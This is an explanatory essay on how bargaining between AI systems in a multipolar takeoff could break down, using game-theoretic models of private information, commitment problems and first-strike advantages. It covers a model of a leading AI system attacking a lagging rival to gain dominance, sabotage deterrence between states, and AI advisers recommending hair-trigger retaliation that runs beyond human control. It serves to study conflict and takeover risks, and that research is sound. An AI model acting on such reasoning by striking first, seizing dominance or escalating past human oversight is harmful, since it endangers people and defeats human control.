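# Bargaining between AI systems in a multipolar takeoff: how strategic pressure could lead to high-stakes conflict

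## What a bargaining problem is and what a multipolar takeoff is

Bargaining between AI systems is how two or more systems, or the companies and governments that rely on them, settle who gets what when their interests partly conflict. Researchers study it because talks between powerful parties can break down, and the resulting fight can leave all of them worse off than a deal would have. Much of this work concerns a possible multipolar takeoff, a period in which several AI systems of comparable strength become more capable very quickly and no single one is in charge.

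Suppose two companies have AI systems that do most of their research, and the systems work out that they could build a better successor agent together than either could alone. A successor agent is an AI system that another AI system designs to act in its place. The successor needs a specification, a document that sets out its values and how it should behave, and each system wants the specification to give more weight to its own company's interests. Both gain if they agree on the wording. Otherwise, each goes back to working alone, or one tries to wreck the other's project. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists the content of such a specification among the things AI systems may bargain over, along with shares of computing power, legal settlements and payment for the AI systems' own labour. The paper follows the economist Thomas Schelling in using "bargaining" broadly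 to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, which includes automated trading and diplomacy between national AI projects.

The two systems face a bargaining problem, a situation in which the parties gain from agreeing but prefer different agreements. A party's outside option is what it does, and gets, if they reach no agreement. A bargaining failure occurs when the parties make incompatible demands and so reach no agreement. In DiGiovanni's example, one side insists on 50% of a resource and the other on 70%. Each then turns to its outside option, which can be as mild as leaving the resource alone or as bad as starting a war.

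*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines costly conflict as an outcome that every party likes less than some other available outcome. The essay, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, is the central text on this subject. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with abilities as general as a person's.) Costly conflict can be nonviolent. For example, two systems might leave a data centre idle because they cannot agree on shares, though both would have preferred almost any division to none. A surprise attack that leaves both sides poorer also qualifies, even if no talks took place.

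### How this differs from a prisoner's dilemma

Discussions of failed cooperation often start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. The research agenda of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity whose researchers worked on conflict between advanced AI systems, gives the standard example from international politics, the arms race. Both countries would be better off if both disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds weapons.

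Mutual disarmament is the only outcome that both countries prefer to the race, so a contract that bound them both would be enough to solve their problem. In a bargaining problem, the parties must also agree on which contract to sign. The two systems in the opening example could have a perfect means of enforcing agreements and still fail to reach one, because each prefers a different agreement.

The game of Chicken is a closer match. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The game has two stable outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other does not. Game theorists call these Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Each driver prefers the outcome in which the other swerves, and if both hold out for their preferred outcome, they crash. Real disputes usually combine the difficulty of agreeing on terms with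 the difficulty of keeping to them.

### The bargaining range and the puzzle of war

Suppose systems A and B contest a prize worth 1, say a block of computing power that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 0.2 whoever wins. Each can then expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting, so each prefers any share above 0.3 to a fight. B gets more than 0.3 only if A gets less than 0.7, so both are better off with any split in which A's share is between 0.3 and 0.7, an interval called the bargaining range.

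The same reasoning works for other numbers. If A wins with probability *p*, and fighting destroys value worth *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, then A expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a fight and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer a deal to fighting if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, a range whose width is the sum of the two losses. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, the range moves to between 0.6 and 1 but stays the same width. So unequal strength changes who should get more, but gives neither side a reason to fight. If the losses rise to 0.4 each, with even odds, the range widens to between 0.1 and 0.9. A more destructive war therefore leaves more deals that both sides prefer to fighting, and also a larger gap between the best and worst deals a party might have to accept.

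These are ex ante figures, calculated before anyone knows who wins. Ex post, once the outcome is known, the winner has 0.8 and the loser has −0.2, so the winner did better than by settling for half. The fight was still wasteful, because both would have been better off if the loser had handed over the prize, leaving the winner with 1 and the loser with 0. Clifton and colleagues use this ex post standard in their definition of costly conflict.

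The calculation assumes that the parties agree on the odds, that neither likes to gamble, and that they can divide the prize. The last assumption is less important because the parties can use a lottery to decide who gets a prize they can't divide. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes two countries that want the same territory and both trust a war simulator. They can run the simulator once and give the territory to whichever side wins. With the numbers above, each country would expect 0.5 from the simulated war, against 0.3 from a real one. The arrangement depends on the loser honouring the result.

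The political scientist James Fearon made this reasoning central to the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that under very broad conditions there are peaceful bargains that both states would prefer to war, whereas many scholars had held that states fight when no such bargain exists. He also argued that the usual explanations for war leave out what stops leaders from finding one. Powell (2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle. Fighting typically destroys resources, so there is usually some way to divide what existed before the war that would have given each side more than it has afterward. The puzzle looks even harder for advanced AI systems, because very capable agents ought to be good at finding deals that are better for everyone when they exist.

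### Three reasons capable agents might still fight

Clifton and colleagues answer the puzzle for agents that maximise expected utility, which means they always choose whatever gives them the best average result by their own estimate of the odds. They name three main causes of costly conflict between such agents. The first is private information. A party knows its own strength or willingness to fight but has reasons not to reveal it, so the other side has to gamble on how much to demand. The second is the inability to commit, where the parties would accept a settlement but cannot bind themselves to keep it. The third is miscoordination, where peaceful settlements are available but the parties are unsure of each other's plans and hold out for different settlements.

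Private information and the inability to commit are Fearon's explanations for conflict. Powell's summary of Fearon's article lists a third, prizes that the parties cannot divide, but Fearon himself thought that essentially two mechanisms could resolve the puzzle. Clifton and colleagues discuss indivisible prizes in an appendix and treat them as a cause of conflict only where the parties cannot draw lots.

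Miscoordination, their main addition to Fearon's two causes, requires a wrong guess about how the other side will play. In Chicken, for example, both drivers may go straight because each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. Rational agents can make such guesses. Hidden strength or a worthless promise, by contrast, can lead to war even when each side correctly predicts how the other will play. DiGiovanni's later model puts still more weight on miscoordination. It assumes away private information and unreliable promises, yet its two agents can still lock in demands that add up to more than there is to divide.

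Clifton and colleagues believe that their full taxonomy, which has six entries, covers every case apart from a few implausible ones. Their informal argument for this seems sound for the agents they describe, but actual AI systems may not be such agents. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda points out that systems with humans in the loop, or systems produced by some kinds of training, may run on a messy set of rules of thumb that no utility function captures well. These systems could blunder into a conflict that no calculation supported. The three causes are therefore best read as the ones that would remain even if AI systems made no mistakes in reasoning.

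Preferences also affect the width of the range. If A and B are spiteful, and each counts every unit the other ends up with as half a unit lost to itself, the range in the worked example shrinks from 0.3–0.7 to roughly 0.43–0.57, because the damage a fight does to the opponent partly makes up for its cost. A narrower range is easier to miss. With enough spite, there is no deal that both prefer to fighting, and the fight no longer meets the definition of a costly conflict, however much it destroys. Clifton and colleagues consider such extreme cases unlikely, and worry more that milder spite, or a taste for risk, will make the other causes worse.

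### Multipolar takeoff

A multipolar takeoff is a period of rapid AI progress in which several AI systems or projects hold great power and none is dominant. In a unipolar takeoff, one of them pulls so far ahead that it has little need to bargain. If A in the worked example were certain to win a fight and would lose only 0.01 by it, A would refuse any share below 0.99, leaving almost nothing to discuss. Serious bargaining takes at least two parties that can hurt each other or do without each other. The parties need not be autonomous AI agents. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda stresses that catastrophic failures of cooperation could also occur among people who use narrow but powerful AI tools.

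Whether a takeoff would be multipolar depends a good deal on how smooth it is. The same agenda suggests that sudden jumps in capability make a single winner more likely than gradual progress does. If three months of work bring modest gains, a developer three months ahead is only modestly stronger than its rivals, but if they bring a decisive advance, the leader may be too far ahead to catch by the time anyone else makes it. A multipolar takeoff is also more likely if rivals can reproduce new methods quickly, because a lead then matters less. Secrecy makes it less likely, above all if a developer keeps its best model to itself and uses it to speed up its own research, which extends its lead further.

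According to the agenda, one dominant actor lowers the chance of conflict, but only once its dominance is complete. The agenda also notes that the international relations literature has no simple answer about which distribution of power is safest.

In late 2026 the leading AI developers have similarly capable models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that scores AI models on a common set of tests, launched a new version of its index on 27 October with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one point behind. The next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took the lead with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis lists at 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second at about 62, five points above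 GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed a day later with 61, the company's fourth release in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work such as chip design and finance.

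The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind these companies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as an open-weight one. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

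A 93-day lead is short at the present pace of progress, but it would be long if AI systems took over most AI research and progress that now takes two years took three months.

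## How hidden information and shifting power defeat a settlement both sides prefer

Suppose A and B are again dividing a prize worth 1, but A does not know how strong B is. A makes one offer, and if B refuses it, they fight. A strong B would win a fight 65% of the time and a weak B 35% of the time, and each side loses 0.15 by fighting, whoever wins. A weak B expects 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2 from a fight, so it accepts any offer of 0.2 or more. A strong B expects 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5 and refuses anything less.

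A's safe offer is 0.5, which B accepts whatever its strength, leaving A with the other 0.5. A can also offer 0.2. A weak B accepts, which leaves A with 0.8, but a strong B fights, and A can then expect only 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2. If *q* is the chance that B is weak, the low offer gives A an average of 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*. That is better than the safe 0.5 whenever *q* is above 0.5. At *q* = 0.7, the low offer is worth 0.62, so A makes it, and a fight follows 30% of the time.

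When the two sides fight, both would have preferred any deal that gave B between 0.5 and 0.8, even though A reasoned correctly from what it knew. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes A's choice as a trade-off between risk and return. A more generous offer is more likely to keep the peace but leaves less for the side that makes it, and the best offer usually carries some risk of war.

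DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the general condition for this kind of gamble. If a strong B wins with probability *p*<sub>S</sub> and a weak B with probability *p*<sub>W</sub>, A makes the low offer when the chance that B is strong is below

(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>) / (*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>),

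where *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' losses from fighting. With the numbers above, this is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. If each side stood to lose 0.3 instead of 0.15, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure that B was weak. More uncertainty about B's strength has the opposite effect. If a strong B won 80% of fights and a weak B only 20%, A would make the low offer even if it thought B was probably strong, as long as the chance of weakness was above one in three.

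B can't solve the problem by announcing that it is strong. A weak B would make the same announcement, because it would gain 0.3 if A believed it. Fearon pairs this incentive to misrepresent with private information. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, mentions a story that the Soviets made their fighter fleet look larger at military parades by having the same planes circle back over the horizon and fly past again.

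### Why AI systems may be hard to read

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that an AI system's strength will be harder to judge than an army's. Developers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are standard tests, often multiple-choice, and there is no obvious way to turn a score into a chance of winning a conflict. Armies mostly use weapons that have been used before, whereas a conflict with AI systems might be over access to information or control of parts of the internet, and few such conflicts have taken place. AI systems also learn their strategies in training instead of following ones written by a designer, so outsiders have little idea how a system will pursue its goals. Its behaviour in tests may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in unfamiliar settings.

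Goldstein is writing about war between AI systems and people, and some of the argument is weaker for two AI systems. Two systems that learned from similar data by similar methods may not analyse the same evidence as differently as people and machines might. Difficulty in predicting who would win also doesn't by itself prevent a settlement if the prediction is equally hard for both sides. If both systems put the odds at even because they can't tell who would win, they still have a range of deals to choose from.

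Bargaining can fail when the two sides' estimates of who would win a fight diverge. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.3. If fighting would bring each side losses of 0.15, both expect a net 0.55 from it, and no division of a prize worth 1 gives both of them that much. Very careful reasoners would treat each other's confidence as evidence and bring their estimates closer together. But each would also suspect the other of bluffing, and Goldstein thinks bluffing could have an unusually large effect when capabilities are so uncertain.

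AI developers have information that their rivals lack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that satellite images can give a fair idea of how much computing power a data centre holds but can't show which algorithms it runs. According to the essay, this uncertainty will probably grow as developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer, though a spy inside the leading project would reduce it considerably.

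### When disclosure ends the secrecy, and when it doesn't

Verifiable disclosure means revealing private information in a form the other side can check. Suppose B can let A's inspectors measure its strength. A strong B does so, because proof of its strength raises A's offer from 0.2 to 0.5. A weak B would rather refuse, but A would then infer that it is weak, because a strong B would have let the inspectors in. A therefore offers each type of B just enough for it to accept, so they never fight.

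When there are many levels of strength, the strongest type discloses its strength so that A does not mistake it for the average. The next strongest is then the strongest of those still silent and has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the weakest. Game theorists call this unravelling. As DiGiovanni and Clifton note, it means that the mere possibility of verifiable disclosure is often enough to remove the problem.

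Unravelling can fail if A isn't sure that B can prove anything, since B may be silent only because it can't. It can also fail if proof takes too many resources. DiGiovanni and Clifton focus on a different obstacle, which is that inspectors sent to verify a country's strength would also discover a vulnerability. In their example, a country has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but would lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it does not attack without knowing which is which. Inspectors who come to count the army will also learn where the weak point is.

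Suppose such an attack would cost B 0.1. A strong B that lets the inspectors in gets an offer of 0.5 but loses 0.1 to the surprise attack, which leaves it with 0.4. If it stays silent and fights, it can expect 0.5. So a strong B stays silent, and A, again unable to tell strong from weak, gambles as before. This problem may be severe for AI systems. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a neural network may not have cleanly separated parts, so a system might have to hand over its source code or all its parameters to prove anything about itself. A rival could also use that information to work out how to exploit the system.

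Ordinary disclosure is enough if B can show its strength without revealing the weak point. Otherwise, B needs to make disclosure depend on what A has committed to. Suppose A commits to give B 0.55 if B proves strong and 0.25 if B proves weak, and never to attack the weak point. B commits to disclose only if A has made this commitment. A strong B now gets 0.55 instead of 0.5, and a weak B gets 0.25 instead of 0.2. With a 70% chance that B is weak, A can expect 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.66, which is more than the 0.62 it expected from gambling. Both sides gain because they avoid the losses from a war.

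DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if agents can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on each other's commitments, then any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each agent at least what it could secure against the others' harshest response. This includes every efficient outcome that meets that condition, where "efficient" means that no alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

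Each agent discloses only if the other does, and this circularity has to be resolved. In the basic proof, each agent commits to punishing the others unless they have made exactly the expected commitments, which makes the arrangement brittle. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version for computer programs that simulate one another. Each program discloses and cooperates if its simulation shows the other doing the same. The programs also have a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, which stops the simulations from running forever but makes the programs slightly exploitable and the equilibrium only approximate.

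Conditional disclosure can also help when there is no weak point to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two firms that want the same good. Each privately values it at between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Both firms pay their bids, but only the higher bidder gets the good, much as both sides in an arms race pay for their weapons. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and each bids half the square of that value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the firms bid 0.32 and 0.18, and the second firm pays its 0.18 for nothing. With conditional disclosure, they could agree that the firm with the lower value will bid nothing and the other will pay a token amount. The expected net gain for a firm with a value of 0.8 would then be almost 0.64 instead of 0.32.

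The theorem proves that good equilibria exist but does not guarantee that agents will reach them. The same game can also have bad equilibria, and the agents may disagree about which good one they want. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires.

### When power is about to shift

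Hidden information is a poor explanation for long conflicts. Fearon observed that after the first few years of a war, the fighters usually understand each other's strength and resolve well. Yet Powell cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Learning more can also make war more likely. In Powell's reading of 1939, the British government became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Powell therefore looks for causes of war that operate even when no one is hiding information.

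Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 in each of two years, and each knows everything about the other. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 and gives the winner the whole prize from then on. A would win a fight this year with probability 0.7, but B is growing faster, so next year that probability will be only 0.2.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and B can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. That adds up to 1.8 out of a possible 2, so a deal could leave both better off. For example, A could take 0.7 each year, for a total of 1.4, and leave B with 0.6.

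Next year, A can expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a fight. If B makes the last offer, it will offer 0.1, whatever it promised the year before, and A will have to accept. B can at most add the whole of this year's prize, which brings A's total to 1.1. A does better by attacking. B would gladly give A a total of 1.4 to prevent the war, but it has no way to bind itself to be generous later, which is known as a commitment problem.

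The figure of 1.1 depends on who has more bargaining power in next year's talks. If the two sides split next year's savings from peace evenly, A gets 0.2 that year and 1.2 in total, so it still attacks. Waiting would be worth as much as fighting only if A could insist on the best terms B would accept, which give A a share of 0.3.

Powell's general condition allows for this best case. Bargaining is bound to fail if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is everything there is to divide, minus what the two sides could secure by fighting today. In the example, the value of fighting for B rises by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7, and the surplus is also 0.2, so the condition is just short of being met. If A's chance of winning fell to 0.1 instead of 0.2, war would follow no matter who made the last offer.

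For patient parties that go on bargaining indefinitely, Powell derives a simpler rule for a single shift in power. The declining side attacks if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that a fight destroys. If a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 0.25 leads to war. If it destroys half, no fall is large enough.

### Why faster progress makes the shift larger

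In the two-year example, suppose B grows more slowly, so that A's chance of winning falls only from 0.7 to 0.6. A can still get 0.5 next year by threatening war, even if B makes the last offer. B can therefore credibly offer A up to 1.5 over the two years, more than the 1.3 A expects from a war, and they settle. If B gains ground five times as fast, A's chance falls by 0.5 in the same year, and they fail to settle.

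More frequent talks alone would not help much. B can compensate A only from what is available to divide before the balance of power shifts, and a faster shift leaves less time for that, however often they meet.

Rapid progress can shift power by making an existing lead worth more, though it does not shift power if both sides grow stronger in proportion. Suppose B is one month ahead of A, both double in strength every month, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. B is then twice as strong as A, and A's chance is one in three. If AI systems take over the research and strength now doubles every ten days, a one-month lead amounts to three doublings. B becomes eight times as strong as A, and A's chance falls to one in nine. By Powell's rule, this fall of about 0.22 is enough for war if a fight would destroy 15% of the prize, but not if it would destroy 20%.

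Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts of this kind. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Sudden gains may be especially dangerous because they leave little time to find allies or reach an agreement. Goldstein is again writing about people and AI systems, where AI progress shifts power because people do not get stronger along with it. Between two AI systems, progress shifts power only if one improves more than the other.

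The parties might try to bargain over the shift itself. B could promise to grow more slowly, or give A some of its computing power. Fearon studied a case like this, in which each concession makes the other side stronger and so able to demand more. As Powell reports, the two sides never fight if strength changes smoothly with each concession, because the side giving ground always prefers to give up another small slice. War requires a jump in strength, as when a mountain pass changes hands. In Powell's version, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to ensure a fight, which is again 0.25 if a fight destroys a fifth of the prize. Two AI projects could probably trade computing power in small slices, but a method that lets one of them automate its research seems more likely to cause a jump. A promise to slow down must also be checked, which brings back the problem of disclosure.

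It is unclear how often shifting power has caused wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that large, rapid economic shifts are extremely rare. An AI takeoff might bring such a shift, so the historical record offers limited reassurance.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The two-year example assumes that the winner takes everything for good. If B could recover from a defeat and grow faster than A again, A would face the same problem a year later and would also have suffered the losses of a war. An attack therefore makes sense for A only if it does lasting damage.

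### The advantage of striking first

Power can also shift depending on who moves first. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, and a fight destroys a fifth of the prize. Each side can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize from attacking first. No division gives both sides that much, so neither can trust the other to keep to a settlement. A side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike, so Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another shift in power. His condition for war has the same form as before, but Δ is now a side's chance of winning if it attacks first minus its chance if it is attacked. Here Δ is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, which is above the threshold of 0.25.

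Larger losses can remove the temptation to strike first. If the fight destroyed 30% of the prize instead of 20%, striking first would be worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455 to A, less than the 0.5 it would get from an even split. Early warning reduces the advantage of striking first. If B's sensors gave it time to prepare, so that A won only 55% of the time after striking first, the attack would be worth 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 even with the original losses. These two effects are the main reason to doubt that fast-growing AI systems would inevitably attack each other. But losses deter an attacker only if they also fall on it, and a warning helps only if it arrives in time for B to prepare.

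Keeping up such a deterrent is expensive too. Powell notes that a state may attack because it can't bear the cost of deterring its rival forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the permanent expense of deterring the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

For AI systems, time may matter as much as strength. The polarity problem is the question of how likely it is that a takeoff will end with a single dominant AI system instead of several. The Lag-Attack-Defence model reduces it to three quantities, namely how long an attack takes to prepare, how long a defence takes to prepare, and how far the second system lags behind the first. The leader starts on an attack as soon as it is able to, and the laggard starts on a defence as soon as it is able to. The leader wins if

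attack time < lag + defence time.

For example, if an attack takes 40 days to prepare, a defence takes 30 and the lag is 15, the leader strikes five days before the laggard is ready. With a lag of 5 days, the laggard is ready five days before the strike. The time each system takes to become powerful makes no difference if it is the same for both. The leader is certain to win if the lag alone is longer than the attack takes to prepare. With a 93-day lag like the one Raschka measured for the best open-weight model, the laggard would therefore lose unless an attack took more than three months to prepare.

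In a fuller version of the model, the systems decide whether to attack by weighing the possible gains against the risks. A leader that expects sanctions or retaliation after a failed attack is more cautious. So is a system that does not know whether it is ahead, because if it is behind, its attack is less likely to succeed and it may need its resources for defence. Systems are also more cautious when they have many rivals, since an attacker would have to defeat them all.

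This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, in which hidden information caused fights because A gambled on too low an offer. The Lag-Attack-Defence model leaves out bargaining, so uncertainty affects only how risky an attack looks. Secrecy may therefore make a surprise attack less tempting while making a settlement harder to reach. The model also assumes, optimistically, that a completed defence stops every later attack.

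### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply similar reasoning to governments in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals will respond with preventive sabotage. This could range from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects to be sabotaged if it races too far ahead has a reason not to try.

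In Powell's terms, the laggard is the declining side, and superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) causes the shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains why promises would not reassure the laggard. The essay gives a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. No outside power could then punish that country for breaking earlier agreements. The laggard might be happy to see its rival build superintelligence if it could be sure of sharing the benefits, but it can't be.

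Hendrycks and colleagues propose two ways to make this standoff more stable. States would agree on a ladder of escalation, so that everyone knows which response to expect. They would also make their AI projects more transparent to each other, with inspections that protect confidential information. Such inspections would be a form of partial disclosure, like showing the army without revealing its weak point.

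The critics mostly doubt that states could monitor or sabotage their rivals well enough for the threat to work. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress, and predicts that the huge stakes and the uncertainty would make each side's calculations volatile. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical.

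Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage dangerous projects anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. MIRI agrees that states will not be passive. The two sides largely accept that states will be tempted to sabotage, but disagree about whether anyone can turn that temptation into stable deterrence.

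The models in this section partly support the critics. A state that can't see how far its rival has progressed may strike too early or too late. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection suggests, sabotage that only delays a project does not solve the commitment problem, and the saboteur may have to strike repeatedly.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it seems, because nuclear deterrence relies on enormous losses for both sides. Sabotage is a believable threat partly because the losses would be much smaller, but smaller losses also make attacking more tempting. By Powell's rule, if a fight destroyed only 5% of the prize, a first-strike advantage of just over five percentage points would rule out a settlement. The risk that sabotage will escalate into a larger war raises the expected losses, so that risk may deter an attack more than the sabotage itself does.

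*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that more common knowledge about AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but that a country might become more worried once it learned what its adversary was doing. The two-year example shows how transparency could backfire. A attacks because it can see that its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.2, and it would have settled if it had expected its odds to stay the same.

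## Why AI systems can start a conflict before they can bargain well

An AI system needs very little skill to get into a high-stakes dispute. It needs control of something that others want and some way to do damage, such as the ability to break into their computers. It does not have to understand its rival, or even realise that they are in a dispute.

Settling a conflict without a damaging fight may take much more ability than starting one. The system has to work out what the other side wants and would accept. It should also foresee later disputes, so that the two sides can agree how to handle them before their positions harden. If a settlement depends on promises, the system may have to inspect its rival's inner workings or design a successor that others can inspect more easily. Clifton and colleagues describe two such arrangements. AI systems could let rivals examine copies of themselves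 until the rivals understand which commitments are in place, or they could build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

Clifton and colleagues suggest that early in a slow multipolar takeoff, AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design complete successors, examine a rival's workings or reflect on their own thinking well enough to anticipate future conflicts. Until they gain these abilities, they may be little better than people at dealing with private information and commitment problems. The argument also applies to systems less capable than AGI, since they could do serious damage too.

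The risk of a fight depends on how many disputes the systems have before they learn to bargain well. Suppose two systems have ten serious disputes a year, and each dispute has a 2% chance of ending in a fight until they learn. If learning takes two years, the chance of at least one fight is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. If it takes six months, the chance is about 10%. But faster progress doesn't lower the risk if disputes also become four times as frequent, because the systems then have the same twenty disputes in six months.

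### Why bargaining skill might lag behind

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) argue in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that the abilities that make an AI system intelligent don't necessarily make it good at bargaining. They also argue that a system might not need to be good at avoiding bargaining failures in order to take over.

The way AI systems are trained gives some support to this view. A model that writes code or attacks a test network gets quick feedback on whether it succeeded, and it can try again thousands of times. But there are no past disputes between powerful AI systems to learn from, and after a real failure, nobody might be able to apply the lesson.

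This claim may not always hold, because a system with several strong rivals would probably have to bargain for allies to take over. Companies also have commercial reasons to train models that negotiate well. But a company that wants its model to win better prices may reward it for pushing hard, which is a different skill from avoiding a breakdown in talks.

### Loyal systems and hair-trigger commitments

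Poor bargaining could cause a disaster even if every AI system were loyal to its owner. Two governments might leave most military decisions to AI systems because they mistakenly believe the systems are extremely good at them. Each system could then recommend a hair-trigger commitment, a binding threat to retaliate at once if the other side crosses some line. Each government might agree after its system explains exactly what the threat involves and sincerely argues that it is the best strategy and won't lead to catastrophe.

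An incident then triggers one of the threats, and the retaliation triggers the other. The fighting moves too fast for officials to intervene, or they decide that their AI systems can still run a war better than they can. The systems keep fighting because neither can tell how determined the other is, and both sides are devastated.

In this scenario, the systems' advice could rest on a single bad estimate, with no one lying, rebelling or knowingly taking an enormous risk. Suppose a threat gains 0.2 if the other side gives way and loses 1 if it doesn't. A system that estimates a 95% chance of success would calculate an average gain of 0.14 and recommend the threat. If the true chance is 80%, the threat loses 0.04 on average.

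### How well current models bargain

In experiments, current language models rarely fail to reach a deal, but they are less impressive on price. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated online businesses and haggled with simulated suppliers. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal, and the model turned the deal down in 72 of those. Models were also scored on the share of the bargaining range they kept. Accepting the supplier's opening quote would have scored 0.50. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.81, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.60.

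Models also have trouble finding deals that are good for both sides. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in which AI buyers and sellers with private preferences negotiate over online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flats. The contracts cover price and other terms, such as delivery time and length of lease. Changing the price only moves money from one side to the other, but changing the other terms can make both sides better off. For example, if a landlord values a long lease and a tenant doesn't mind one, both can gain from a long lease at a lower rent.

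The five models in the study ran out of time in at most 8.2% of tasks. But their agreements produced on average only 57% to 67% of the joint surplus (the total gain to both sides) possible under the best contract. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, though many of those were lopsided. No model reached agreements that were both efficient and fair more than 8.9% of the time, even though a 72–28 split of the maximum counted as fair.

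These inefficient contracts are a very mild form of costly conflict by Clifton and colleagues' definition. They show that models miss good deals, which is some evidence that AI systems can start a conflict before they can bargain well, but not that models are likely to fight.

Language models may bargain badly mainly because they don't make good use of what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate ten contract terms for the sale of a car. In some trials, they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. The models understood the list and reasoned about it early on, but it often didn't help them. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one, because the seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking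 for enough in return.

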